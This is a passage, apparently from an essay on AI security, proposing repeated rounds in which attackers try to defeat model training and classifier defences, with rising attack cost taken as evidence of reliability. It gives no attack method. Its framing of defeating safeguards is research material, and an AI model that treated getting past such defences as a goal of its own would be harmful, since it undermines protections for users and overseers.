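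After each round, the developers would retrain their models and classifiers, and new attackers would try again. If the cost of a working skill kept rising until even well-funded teams failed, that would be evidence that training and classifiers can become reliable. If new teams kept succeeding at a cost criminals could afford, that would be evidence that these defences only delay attackers. Even a favourable result would need repeating as attackers improve because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, testing can't prove that a defence is robust.
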